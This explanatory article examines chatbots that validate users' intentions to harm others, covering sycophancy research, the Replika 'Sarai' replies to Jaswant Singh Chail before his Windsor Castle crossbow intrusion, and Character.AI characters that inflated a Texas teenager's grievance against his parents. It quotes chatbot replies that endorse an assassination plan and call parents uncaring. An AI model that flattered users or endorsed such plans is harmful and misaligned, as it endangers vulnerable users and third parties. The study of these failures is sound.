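# Chatbots that validate users' intentions to harm other people

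## What it means for a chatbot to validate an intention to harm

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which generate text from patterns learned from enormous collections of writing. People use chatbots for work and, increasingly, for private troubles. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites national surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 24% for mental health. In a number of documented cases, users have described anger at a parent, a former partner, a stranger or a public figure, and the chatbot has taken their side, occasionally to the point of approving an attack.

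In one early case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created in the app Replika. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023), he wrote to it on December 17: "I believe my purpose is to assassinate the Queen of the royal family." Sarai answered, "That's very wise," as quoted in the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he asked why, the chatbot replied that it knew he was "very well trained." It had little information beyond what he typed.

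### Companions, assistants, third parties and sycophancy

Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are companion chatbots, meaning that their makers sell them as friends, partners or characters. California wrote the category into law in 2025 with *SB243*. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the definition covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across many interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service.

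An assistant chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a general-purpose tool for writing, coding and looking things up, but some people treat it as a confidant. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Of the messages whose model they could identify, 81% involved GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in several of the 2025 cases. Every participant had expressed friendship or romantic interest toward the chatbot. Whether a company sells a chatbot as a companion or an assistant is therefore a poor guide to how a particular lonely or angry person uses it.

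A third party is someone outside the conversation whom the user may harm afterward. Developers acknowledge such people in writing. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good judgment. Researchers first treated it mostly as a problem about truth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects the earlier definitions, including Perez and colleagues' 2022 observation that models repeat back a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues' widely used definition of a sycophantic reply as one that matches the user's beliefs rather than the truth. This definition works for arithmetic but less well for a complaint about a sister, where there is no correct answer to check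 against. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) therefore adds the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image, and notes that neither users nor developers can easily spot it in a single exchange.

A definition this broad could include ordinary kindness. To avoid this, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires three conditions together: the user gives a cue (a belief, a preference, a view of himself), the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift compromises independent judgment or needed correction. Warmth and appropriate empathy do not qualify on their own. The reply does not have to be false. If a chatbot declares the sister guilty only because the user wanted to hear it, the reply is sycophantic even if it turns out to be right.

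### Five kinds of reply

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt his sister because she has turned their mother against him. The chatbot's reply can do any of five things, and a long reply may do several. Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes to classify the messages in their logs, each a label with a definition and examples. The table lists the five things a reply can do beside the nearest codes.

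| Kind of reply | Invented example | Nearest code in Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the feeling | "You sound furious, and worn out by it." | Validates anger or violent feelings "(not the act)" |
| Affirming the grievance as fact | "She has been working against you for years." | None of its own; partly positive affirmation, partly endorsement of a delusion |
| Endorsing the plan | "She has it coming, and you'd be right to do it." | Facilitates or suggests violence |
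| Supplying practical help | (no example) | Facilitates or suggests violence |
| Discouraging the act | "Please stay away from her tonight and call someone you trust." | Discourages violence |

In everyday use, "validation" can mean any of the first three, which causes a lot of confusion because only the first can be good care.

The man knows whether he is angry, so a chatbot can acknowledge his anger without asserting anything about anyone else. Moore and colleagues point to clinical work suggesting that patients can benefit from talking about thoughts of harming others, though they add that indulging the fantasy may not help and could make things worse. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought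 out affirming replies for support. A chatbot that coldly refused every angry message would fail those people. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes its employee Jason Wolfe, who described new guidance on delusions and mania as "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs."

A chatbot that affirms the man's grievance is making a claim about the sister. It has heard only one side of the story, from a person in no state to tell it fairly, and the sister cannot correct it. If the story is wrong, the man now has what looks like a second opinion supporting it. The danger is greatest when the grievance is part of a delusion, a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Moore and colleagues cite cognitive models of psychosis in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if it meets uncritical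 agreement instead of the reality-testing that other people normally provide.

Some grievances are true, and a chatbot that responds with disbelief does not help a woman whose husband beats her. The chatbot can take her seriously without judging whether her account is true, which it cannot check. It can tell her that what she describes is assault and where to find protection. This approach helps a falsely accused third party a lot while taking very little away from the user.

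Endorsing the plan is wrong even if the user's account is true. The sister may have lied to their mother for years, but that would not justify her brother hurting her. Practical help makes the act easier to carry out, and a chatbot can give it without endorsing the plan, for example by answering a neutral-sounding question from a user who stated his purpose ten messages earlier.

The Stanford codes fit this scheme imperfectly. "Facilitates or suggests" covers both endorsement and practical help. The study's model example for that code includes the line "You should burn it all down," which is incitement without a method. A count under this code therefore cannot show how often a chatbot gave usable assistance. Because there is no separate code for grievances, a judgment about another person can also be counted as validation of violent feelings. The codebook illustrates such validation with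 a reply telling the user that another man's conduct "suggests a lack of maturity."

Human raters found this boundary hard too. Moore and colleagues had three people judge 20 test messages for each code and measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.88 for facilitating violence and only 0.41 for validating violent feelings. Twenty messages is a small sample, but the gap is about what one would expect. Most readers recognize incitement when they see it, while a reply can go from "you're angry" to "he wronged you" within a sentence.

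### How developers make a chatbot

The first stage of training is text prediction. Developers run a vast amount of text through a neural network, which is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. At each step, software adjusts the numbers so that the network gets slightly better at predicting the next word or word fragment. The resulting model can continue almost any text with more of the same kind of text. Given the first half of a furious letter, it will tend to produce a furious second half.

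Preference training then turns this model that continues text into something people want to talk to. Raters compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Since nobody could rate every possible reply, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Much of chatbots' clarity and politeness comes from this stage, which can also teach them to refuse dangerous requests.

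People like agreement, so training a chatbot on their preferences can make it sycophantic even if no one intends that. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic in which preference models often favored "convincingly-written sycophantic responses" over more accurate ones that contradicted the user. Feedback from ordinary users can have the same effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* warns that their approval can directly amplify sycophancy, because developers optimize models for immediate preference. The sister in the example doesn't rate the responses, so her interests don't affect the score unless raters or developers deliberately take them into account.

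Product choices can also encourage validation. Memory lets the software carry notes from earlier conversations into new ones, so a grievance from March can shape a reply in June. A persona is a description of a character for the model to play. The BBC reports that Replika's users choose their companion's look and gender, and that paying customers can have it take part in adult role-play. A model playing a devoted partner has a role that favors loyalty. Engagement tuning covers design or training choices that aim at longer or more frequent use. Moore and colleagues note that companies often deny optimizing for time spent. In their logs, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages of romantic interest as after other messages, but this is a correlation, and heavy use may produce the romance as easily as the romance produces heavy use.

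Legislators have begun to use some of these features to define companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots refers to the ability to retain user history and send unsolicited prompts, while California's law mentions neither.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) organizes the research on sycophancy in a similar order, from preference data to the choice of judge to the personal context a model receives about its user. An outsider who reads a troubling reply usually cannot tell which of these produced it.

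### What the evidence can establish

Evidence about chatbots and violence varies widely in strength. A court finding carries the most weight on what one person did and intended, because the parties could contest the evidence. In Chail's case, Hilliard heard six days of psychiatric testimony from three doctors who disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, and explained which opinions he accepted. But a criminal court decides only the questions raised by the charge and the sentence. Here those questions concerned Chail's mind and culpability, not Replika's design. A judgment also includes witnesses' opinions, which are findings only if the judge adopts them.

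A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is much weaker evidence because it sets out the plaintiff's unproven allegations. Complaints about chatbots often quote conversations at length. The quotations may well be accurate, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose them, and the parts they left out could include warnings from the chatbot, or replies worse than those quoted.

Chat logs record what the user and the chatbot wrote, and in what order, but even a full log has gaps. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit a message or ask for a new answer, and Moore and colleagues had to pick one branch of each tree to analyze. They also left out messages that are hidden from users but can influence a reply. Their participants came forward because they believed that chatbots had harmed them, so the sample of 391,562 messages can't be used to estimate how common such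 conversations are among users in general. The team also didn't have medical diagnoses or outcomes for most of the people involved.

In a staged test, researchers write the user's messages themselves and send them to one or more models. Unlike with a real case, they can repeat the test, change a single detail and compare products. The results show only how a model responds to the researchers' script. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how sycophancy varies with wording, argues that a single neutral prompt may understate the risk, since real users often express confidence, distress or a wish for validation.

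Controlled experiments measure how a chatbot's agreement affects people. Researchers randomly assign participants to chatbots that differ in how readily they agree, then compare what the participants think or intend afterward. Random assignment lets them attribute differences between the groups to the chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two such experiments on disputes between people, with 1,604 participants in total. No ethics board would approve an experiment in which the outcome was an assault, so applying these results to violence means extrapolating from ordinary people in ordinary quarrels to a few people in extreme states. The effect on violence could be larger or smaller than the results suggest.

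### Three questions for every case

Purchases, searches and dated messages are the most helpful evidence of whether the intention existed before the chatbot was involved. Diaries are less helpful because they can be edited later. Chail wrote in his journal of removing "the parts of me lying," and the court accepted that he may have rewritten entries to suit a story. If the intention came first, the chatbot did not create it, but its encouragement could still have strengthened the plan.

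A single conversation can contain all five kinds of reply, so one appalling or caring line proves little about the rest. The order of the replies also matters, because discouragement counts for less if the chatbot endorses the plan a few days later, after the user has rephrased it.

What effect those replies had is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot. Timing gives some indication, for instance when a user acts soon after a reply or changes his plan to match it. Users sometimes say that a particular reply led them to act, but usually after an arrest, when they have good reason to look for an explanation, and in several cases while seriously ill.

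## The Windsor Castle intruder and his Replika companion (2021)

Jaswant Singh Chail's intention is easier to trace than most because many dated events precede his first use of Replika. In December 2021 he was a 19-year-old former supermarket worker from near Southampton, whose twin sister had left for university the year before. In 2018 he had gone with his family to Amritsar, the Indian city where British troops fired on a crowd in 1919 and killed hundreds of people. According to Hilliard, Chail told a psychiatrist that early in 2021 he conceived a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the massacre and to give his life a purpose. He combined this plan with ideas from Star Wars, in which the Sith are an order of powerful villains, and came to call himself Darth Chailus.

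### A plan older than the app

Between February and April 2021, Chail applied to the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy, the Army and the Ministry of Defence Police. None of the applications led to a job, and he later admitted that he had made some of them to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas." The Queen usually spent Christmas at Sandringham, a country estate. He tried to get a gun on the dark web, and on November 9 he bought a crossbow. He joined Replika on December 2.

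Chail's own accounts of when he began planning are unreliable. In his journal he traced the plan back to his schooldays, but he later told one of his psychiatrists that he had planned for two or three months and that his earlier accounts had overstated the time. Even by the shortest account, he was planning by September or October, and the date of the crossbow order doesn't depend on his memory.

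Some press accounts wrongly say that Chail formed his plan after discussing it with Sarai. Gizmodo's *Man Whose AI ‘Girlfriend’ Encouraged Him to Assassinate Queen Elizabeth II* reported that, according to prosecutors, Chail hadn't decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai. He reportedly began to form a plan only after the chatbot told him he could succeed "even if she's at Windsor." But he had bought the crossbow more than five weeks before he told Sarai about the Queen on December 17. The prosecutor, Alison Morgan, also described the plan differently in court. She treated the job applications as its first stage and said that a second stage began when they failed (Soteriou, 2023, *Teen who plotted to kill Queen with crossbow at Windsor Castle*).

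Melley (2023), in *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*, wrote that Chail had thought about the assassination since adolescence but had shared the idea only with Sarai. The mistake may have come from misreading this fact to mean that he decided on the killing when he told the chatbot. A milder error appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, where *Incident 569* describes the chatbot as urging Chail to assassinate the Queen. In the exchanges that became public, Chail brought up the killing and Sarai approved of it, whereas "urging" suggests that the idea came from the software.

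### What Sarai replied

Chail and Sarai exchanged several thousand messages in about three weeks. Hilliard gave no total. The most precise figure, 5,280, comes from Guernsey Press' *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late Queen exchanged sex talk* (2023), which reported the testimony of Nigel Blackwood, a psychiatrist who had read the messages. The "more than 5,000" in other reports is presumably the same number rounded. DailyAI's *Man who plotted to kill the Queen was conversing with an AI* (2023) put the total at over 6,000 without naming a witness or explaining the difference, so 5,280 is the better figure to use.

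Descriptions of these messages also vary. The BBC's *Windsor crossbow intruder sent sex texts to chatbot* referred to 5,000 "sexually charged messages," but later says only that many of the December messages were sexually explicit. A total of 5,280 messages over the 23 days from December 2 to December 24 averages about 230 a day. The public has seen very few of them. The Dial's *The AI Accomplice* (2023) reports that lawyers and witnesses read out dozens in court, and the prosecution chose which ones to highlight for journalists.

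Hilliard's remarks record Chail's side of the conversation more fully than Sarai's. Sarai's best-known replies come from reports of the hearing in July 2023, when Morgan read out parts of the chat. Soteriou printed a series of messages that appear to be a single conversation, which starts with Chail announcing that he was an assassin and ends with Sarai assuring him that he could do it. By Hilliard's dates, the messages span at least twelve days, from December 5 to December 17. They also skip December 11, when Sarai told Chail that his purpose was to live.

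The table lists the main exchanges in their original order. Replies in quotation marks come from Soteriou and the Jersey Evening Post's *Star Wars fan encouraged to kill late Queen by AI chatbot jailed*. The other replies are based on Hilliard.

| Date in December 2021 | What Chail raised | Sarai's reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | He was an assassin; was he still good, and did Sarai still love him? | "I'm impressed"; "Absolutely I do" | Approval of him as an assassin |
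| 11 | He would probably die achieving his purpose | It wanted to prevent that; his purpose was to live | Discouragement from dying |
| 13 | Was he mad, delusional or insecure? | It did not think so | Reassurance about his state of mind |
| 17 | His purpose was to assassinate the Queen | "That's very wise" | Endorsement of the plan |
| 22 | Could he go after his target earlier than planned? | That would be all right | Endorsement of the plan |
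| 24 | He would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death | Discouragement, then agreement with a delusion |

Sarai's reply of December 22 may be worse than the famous one of December 17. In the earlier exchange, Chail described a belief about himself, and Sarai praised it. On December 22 he asked for advice on a choice he still had to make, and Sarai told him to go ahead. He booked his train ticket to Windsor the same day. Hilliard doesn't record whether he booked it before or after the exchange, so the reply can't be shown to have prompted the journey.

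The reply of December 13 may have deprived Chail of a chance to get help, although it did not endorse violence. He was asking whether something was wrong with him. A friend who had heard everything he had told Sarai by then, including that he was an assassin and expected to die, would have had good reason to say yes. The next day he told the chatbot that he had heard voices in the static of his car radio.

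Two of the five kinds of reply, practical instructions and encouragement of a grievance, are nearly absent from the published exchanges. The exchanges contain no practical instructions. The closest thing is a line in Chail's journal saying Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle, which is too vague to guide anyone. The published exchanges also don't discuss Amritsar, so there is no sign that Sarai encouraged the historical grievance, which Chail already held. The chatbot's replies expressed approval of him and of what he meant to do.

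Sarai objected to Chail's death on December 11 and December 24, but no published reply objects to the Queen's. When Chail pointed out that assassins kill people, Soteriou reports, Sarai agreed that they do. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said in LBC's *Queen assassin case exposes ‘fundamental flaws’ in AI* (2023) that any human who heard about a plan to kill someone with a crossbow would suggest thinking again. A character written as a devoted girlfriend has a reason within the role to want her boyfriend alive, but no particular reason to care about the person he wants to kill.

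Valentina Pitardi, a researcher at the University of Surrey who has studied Replika, told the BBC that AI friends always agree with their users. This slightly overstates how agreeable Sarai was. It contradicted Chail at least twice, though one of the contradictions barely lasted. On December 18 he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was an AI, "a robot through and through." He asked whether its love had ever been real. On December 19 it told him that their love was real. The Dial presented these lines as one exchange, which hides that Sarai gave him the honest answer first and the comforting one a day later, after he had made clear which he wanted.

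### The reply he remembered

Shortly after 8:10 on Christmas morning, a police protection officer saw Chail walking slowly through a private part of the castle grounds in a metal mask. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. The officer drew his taser and told him to drop the crossbow and kneel. Chail obeyed, and nobody was hurt.

Chail told the police in February 2022 that he had already changed his mind by then. He said he had been hiding in what he considered the perfect position when he remembered that "the woman," meaning Sarai, had told him earlier in the month that his purpose was to live. He decided that he was not a killer and came out. He insisted that the officer's taser had not influenced his decision.

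This story should be treated with caution because nobody else could confirm what Chail was thinking, and he gave it two months after the event, from a psychiatric hospital and under suspicion of a serious crime. At 8:06, about four minutes before he surrendered, he had sent his sister and some thirty other people a video announcing the assassination, with a message that his death was near. When the officer found him, the crossbow was loaded and the safety catch was off. None of this rules out a change of mind, since Chail also said that he didn't care whether the guards shot him or arrested him.

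Hilliard accepted the account and stated as fact that Chail remembered Sarai's words "and so he abandoned his plan." He made this finding while explaining why he considered Chail psychotic by Christmas Day, and he gave Replika no credit for Chail's decision. The reply was two weeks old when Chail remembered it, and Sarai had since called the assassination wise and told him he could go early. Some reports make the reply sound like a last-minute intervention, such as LBC's article, which says Sarai "ultimately" put Chail off a suicide mission.

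If a sentence from Sarai could lead Chail to give up a plan he had worked on for most of a year, its encouragement probably influenced him too. But Hilliard made a finding only about the reply that stopped him. The only evidence about the effect of the encouraging replies is the psychiatrists' opinion.

### Three psychiatrists on the same messages

Chail had pleaded guilty in February 2023, so the hearings dealt with his state of mind. The three psychiatrists disagreed about it. Dr. Brown had been in charge of his care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, since November 2022, and Jonathan Hafferty had been in charge for most of the year before that. Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, interviewed Chail once, for four hours.

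All three had to make sense of figures that Chail said he had seen or heard since childhood, three men and a woman whom he called angels. He thought at times that the woman and the Replika character were the same being. Brown considered this part of a first episode of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that typically involves delusions and hallucinations. The Dial quotes his testimony that Chail regarded the chatbot as "a conduit to a spiritual entity"; Brown did not think Chail had simply mistaken software for a person.

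Brown thought that Chail's lonely, depressed and suicidal state would have made him "particularly vulnerable" to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Chail had also told Brown that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. So apart from any praise for the plan, the app could have made the risk of being shot less of a deterrent. Chail expected to be shot and believed that Sarai would be waiting for him, and on Christmas Eve the chatbot agreed that they would be united in death.

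Hafferty put the most weight on psychosis. In his account, Chail's rejections by the military, sense of failure and wish to die developed into a story about killing the monarch and dying heroically at the hands of her guards. He saw the "emotional and sexual relationship" with Sarai as part of this decline. Chail later reported that he had believed for months that Sarai was real and that he could see and hear her around him. Hafferty noted that Sarai was the first to raise role-play, on December 9, and suggested a romantic kind. Hilliard's summary of Hafferty's evidence includes no opinion on whether the chatbot's replies strengthened the plan.

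Blackwood disagreed that Chail had been psychotic. He saw an isolated, naive and angry young man who was looking for a purpose and for notoriety, and who could summon his imaginary companions at will and knew they were unreal. His evidence included the chat log, in which Chail wondered whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. Blackwood thought this showed that Chail could still tell he was talking to an AI. "None of this speaks to me about a loss of contact with reality," he told the court. Guernsey Press reported that in his oral evidence he took a "neutral" position on whether Chail had realized that Sarai was artificial, which is more cautious than the view Hilliard took from Blackwood's written report.

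Hafferty replied that Chail did test reality now and then but wouldn't accept the results. According to DailyAI, when the chatbot told him that it wasn't real, he said that he had thought it was and that he "would see you in heaven." He then talked about a life together after death. Hilliard found Hafferty persuasive and said Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot was delusional. The exchange is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a reminder such as "I am an AI" will protect users like Chail, because the chatbot told him plainly that it wasn't real a week before he went to Windsor Castle, and he still held the belief.

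Blackwood's view of the chatbot's influence was close to Brown's. He thought its supportive programming "may have served to bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions. Although the two experts disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, and one of them was testifying for the prosecution, both thought it plausible that the replies had strengthened his resolve. This is the best evidence in the case that Sarai's encouragement made a difference, though both men hedged.

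### What the judge decided

Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic on Christmas Day and had probably become psychotic gradually, no earlier than September 2021. He also accepted, contrary to Blackwood's opinion, that Chail was autistic, and found that he had had depression on the border between mild and moderate. Hilliard then had to decide how much of Chail's plan resulted from his illness.

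Hilliard decided that Chail's idea of killing the Queen did not originate in psychosis. Chail's applications to the police and the Guards were central to his reasoning. Chail had told Blackwood in March 2023 that he applied to get near the royal family. Hilliard was sure that this was true, and that by then Chail had no wish to make his purpose look older than it was. He was also sure that Chail had not been psychotic when he applied, because he was working, living at home and not causing the concern that someone losing touch with reality would cause. When the psychosis came, it "attached itself to his pre-existing preoccupations."

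Hilliard made no separate finding that the plan was older than the app, but that order follows if Chail formed the intention in early 2021 and joined Replika in December. He also did not find that Sarai's encouragement had contributed to the crime. He described Brown's and Blackwood's views on this, but his own conclusions about the chatbot concern Chail's delusions and his decision to stop. Chail's guilty plea settled the verdict, so The Dial is wrong to claim that a legal verdict "hinged" on a relationship with an AI product. The relationship with Sarai was one part of the evidence about his mental state at sentencing.

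On October 5, 2023, Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and a further five on extended licence, which is supervision after release, during which the authorities can return him to prison if he breaks the conditions. The nine years consist of 44 months for the treason offense, 16 for carrying the weapon and 48 for the threats to kill. For the treason offense, Hilliard began at 80 months, took off 14 for Chail's mental disorder, and reduced the result by a third for the guilty plea. He made no deduction for the chatbot's encouragement.

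Chail's lesser responsibility also led Hilliard to impose a hybrid order, which combines hospital treatment with a prison sentence. Chail stays at Broadmoor until he is well enough to move to prison, and his time in hospital counts toward his sentence. Hilliard rejected hospital treatment alone because he considered Chail's responsibility still significant. Chail was the first person in the UK since 1981 to be convicted of treason, according to BBC's *Jaswant Singh Chail*. CPS's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty* explains that he was convicted under an 1842 law that covers attempts to injure or alarm the monarch. This is a lesser offense than high treason, of which no one has been convicted since William Joyce, who collaborated with Germany in the Second World War.

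### Luka's response

Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika, was not a party to the case and doesn't appear to have publicly explained Sarai's replies. It did not immediately respond when VICE contacted it in July 2023 for *Man Who Tried to Kill Queen With Crossbow Encouraged By AI Chatbot*. The BBC, the Press Association and Gizmodo also got no response around the time of the sentencing, and The Dial could not reach Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, for an interview.

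Reporters had to rely on Luka's general statements. LBC quoted a promise on Replika's website to take "immediate action" if offline testing showed that a model might behave harmfully. Offline testing does not involve live users, so the promise would not have covered a conversation like Chail's while it was happening. In April 2023, sixteen months after Chail's arrest, Luka wrote in a blog post that it deleted or edited potentially harmful messages when it detected them. The company's terms describe Replika as software "designed to improve your mood and emotional wellbeing" and state that it is not medical care.

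In February 2023, Luka stopped Replika's companions from taking part in erotic role-play, though apparently for reasons other than the Windsor case. The Dial links the decision to pressure from Italy's data regulator, which had objected to the replies children were receiving. Many users were distraught at losing what they regarded as a relationship, and more than a thousand signed a petition. Luka restored the feature for existing customers within months.

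## A Character.AI chatbot and a Texas teenager's anger at his parents (2024)

In December 2024, a Texas mother sued Character Technologies in federal court, saying its chatbots had validated her 17-year-old son's anger at her and her husband for limiting his screen time. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented or imitated characters. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both men. The case is called A.F. v. Character Technologies, after the mother's initials, and her son is referred to as J.F. A second family joined the suit over chatbots' sexualized conversations with an 11-year-old girl.

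Most of what the public knows about J.F.'s conversations comes from allegations in the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). The lawyers reproduced screenshots from J.F.'s phone and stated that they had not edited them. They also wrote that the screenshots were only a fraction of what his parents had found, and that the defendants held the remaining data.

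### The reply about killing parents

J.F. had complained to a chatbot about the limits on his phone use. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024), the chatbot replied that it was sometimes "not surprised" to see news such as "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse." It said it could understand a little why this happens, and added, "I just have no hope for your parents."

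The reply expresses understanding of such killings without telling J.F. to do anything. It is so bad because it treats his parents' rule as the same kind of thing as abuse. The child in the imagined headline had suffered ten years of abuse, while J.F., according to the complaint, had two hours of free screen time a day. The chatbot affirmed and greatly inflated his grievance, but it didn't endorse a plan, because J.F. doesn't mention one in the published exchange. Unlike in Chail's case, where the user brought up killing and the chatbot approved, the chatbot here was the one to bring up killing, after J.F. mentioned a phone rule.

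Some descriptions of the reply go further than its wording. In a heading in the complaint, the lawyers accuse Character.AI of encouraging J.F. to murder his parents, though they write elsewhere that it suggested killing them "might be a reasonable response" to their rules. The press often used the stronger version, as in Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen’s Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024). A.F. testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 under the name Jane Doe. According to the record published by Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*, she said the chatbots had called J.F. killing his parents "an understandable response." Her description was more accurate, because people can understand why a crime happens without finding it reasonable.

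The less famous replies show how the chatbots treated his complaints day to day. When J.F. made the mild complaint that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree," a character replied with a stronger one, that they were "way too protective and won't let you grow up." When his mother forgot to buy him a pencil sharpener, a character called Astolfo compared this to trying to "kill your hobbies" and said it would fit a pattern of neglect. A character modeled on the singer Billie Eilish called him spoiled for putting up with his parents and kept telling him to "just do something about it." This line is closer to incitement than the one about the headline because it tells him to act, although it doesn't specify what he should do.

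J.F. had also begun to hurt himself. When he said he planned to show his parents so that they could help, a character replied that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care," and he agreed. Another character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to call a hotline first if he felt the urge.

### What happened at home

J.F., who is autistic, downloaded the app around April 2023, when he was 15. Apple rated it for ages 12 and up, so his parents' controls did not block it. A.F. alleges that J.F. had never been violent before. Over the next few months he almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and had panic attacks. He told his parents that they were destroying his life and threatened to report them for child abuse.

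In September 2023, A.F. took J.F.'s phone to look for an explanation, and he pushed her. When she took it again in late October, he punched and kicked her and bit her hand, and someone had to restrain him. About a week later, she found a message in which he urged a younger sibling to download Character.AI, which led her to the conversations. The complaint doesn't accuse J.F. of planning to kill anyone. In Senate testimony given under oath but without cross-examination, A.F. said he had developed homicidal thoughts and was living in a residential treatment center under constant monitoring.

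The timing is consistent with the app having changed J.F., but it doesn't show which part of the app was responsible. Both dated assaults happened when his mother took the phone. He may have been reacting to losing the device, or characters he was attached to, rather than to anything the characters had written about her. A.F.'s lawyers argue that he was dependent on the app, and dependence alone could explain the attacks. They give no date for the reply about killings, so it could have come before or after the attacks. J.F. was also at an age when anxiety and depression often first appear.

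His words are better evidence than the timing of his violence, because his accusations of child abuse resemble the characters' descriptions of his parents. A.F.'s case would be considerably stronger if the full logs showed that he began calling the rules abuse only after the characters did. If he had used the word first, it would seem more likely that the characters were repeating him.

### How a character produces a reply

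Anyone can make a character on Character.AI. The complaint describes a form with spaces for a name, a one-line tag, a short description, a greeting and a longer "definition," which often contains sample dialogue. Users can also write a persona, a description of themselves that informs the character's replies. The company's language model generates each new message from the character's details and the conversation. The character's creator writes the greeting but none of the later messages, and can't read other people's conversations with the character.

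Role-play could therefore explain some of what J.F. received. If the form describes a rebellious best friend, the model will probably complain about parents. But the lawyers' own tests suggest that a character's written instructions have limited control over its replies. They created "Maggie," who was supposed to refuse to tell stories, but she told one as soon as a user asked. "Clean Talker," which was instructed not to swear, listed swear words on request. In a new conversation it was more reluctant but still gave some. These are a few examples chosen by one side in a lawsuit, but in each case the character followed the user's request instead of its instructions.

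J.F.'s own conversations contain better evidence. A character presented as a psychologist told him it was almost as if his parents had stolen his childhood, which a psychologist's role doesn't call for. A character called Bully Xiao was harsh to J.F., as its name suggests, and criticized him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention. Yet when he complained about his mother, it insulted her instead. The characters' tone varied with their roles, but in the published screenshots they still sided with him against his parents.

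A.F.'s lawyers blame sycophancy and the outrage that models learn from internet forums. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make a chatbot more likely to validate a user's anger.

### The defense that it is fiction

People may reasonably want chatbots to write about murder. A horror story needs a murderer who means it, and a villain who keeps stopping to recommend counseling wouldn't be convincing. A teenager's friend might also make a remark like the one about the headline without either of them taking it seriously.

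This defense doesn't work well for J.F.'s exchange, because only the character was fictional. He was complaining about real parents, a real phone and a real rule, not writing a story. Unlike the king in a role-play about a poisoning, the potential victim was a real person in the same house. A developer could therefore allow dark fiction while treating a user's account of his own family as real, whatever character he is talking to.

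The rule would be hard to apply because teenagers put their own mothers into stories, and a user who wants the character to stay in role can claim that a real person is invented. The model will sometimes misjudge whether a person is real. When it can't tell, it could step out of the role and ask whether the user is describing his own life. This would briefly interrupt the game, but that seems better than agreeing that someone's actual parents are beyond hope.

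### A minor with a real grievance

J.F.'s parents did limit his screen time and take his phone, so a safeguard that looked for delusions would have found none. The characters misinterpreted these facts, describing the limit first as neglect and then as proof that his parents hated him. A chatbot could have told him that the limit sounded frustrating without giving an opinion about his parents' motives.

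His age made such opinions more dangerous. A 17-year-old generally can't move out after a quarrel and depends on his parents to arrange medical care. J.F.'s parents were taking him to a psychologist and other therapists while he was getting worse. Persuading him that they didn't care could have cut him off from the people best able to help him. The lawyers also cite research showing that impulse control is still developing in adolescence, though that research is about teenagers in general, not J.F.

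Some teenagers do have abusive parents. A chatbot could ask what is happening at home and, if the answer suggests abuse, direct the user to a trusted adult outside the home or a child protection service. A two-hour screen limit would not normally be a reason to give that advice.

### The *Garcia* ruling on speech and products

The same companies used a legal version of the fiction defense in another case. Megan Garcia sued them in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and they argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Her ruling contains no findings about what the chatbot did, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the allegations are true.

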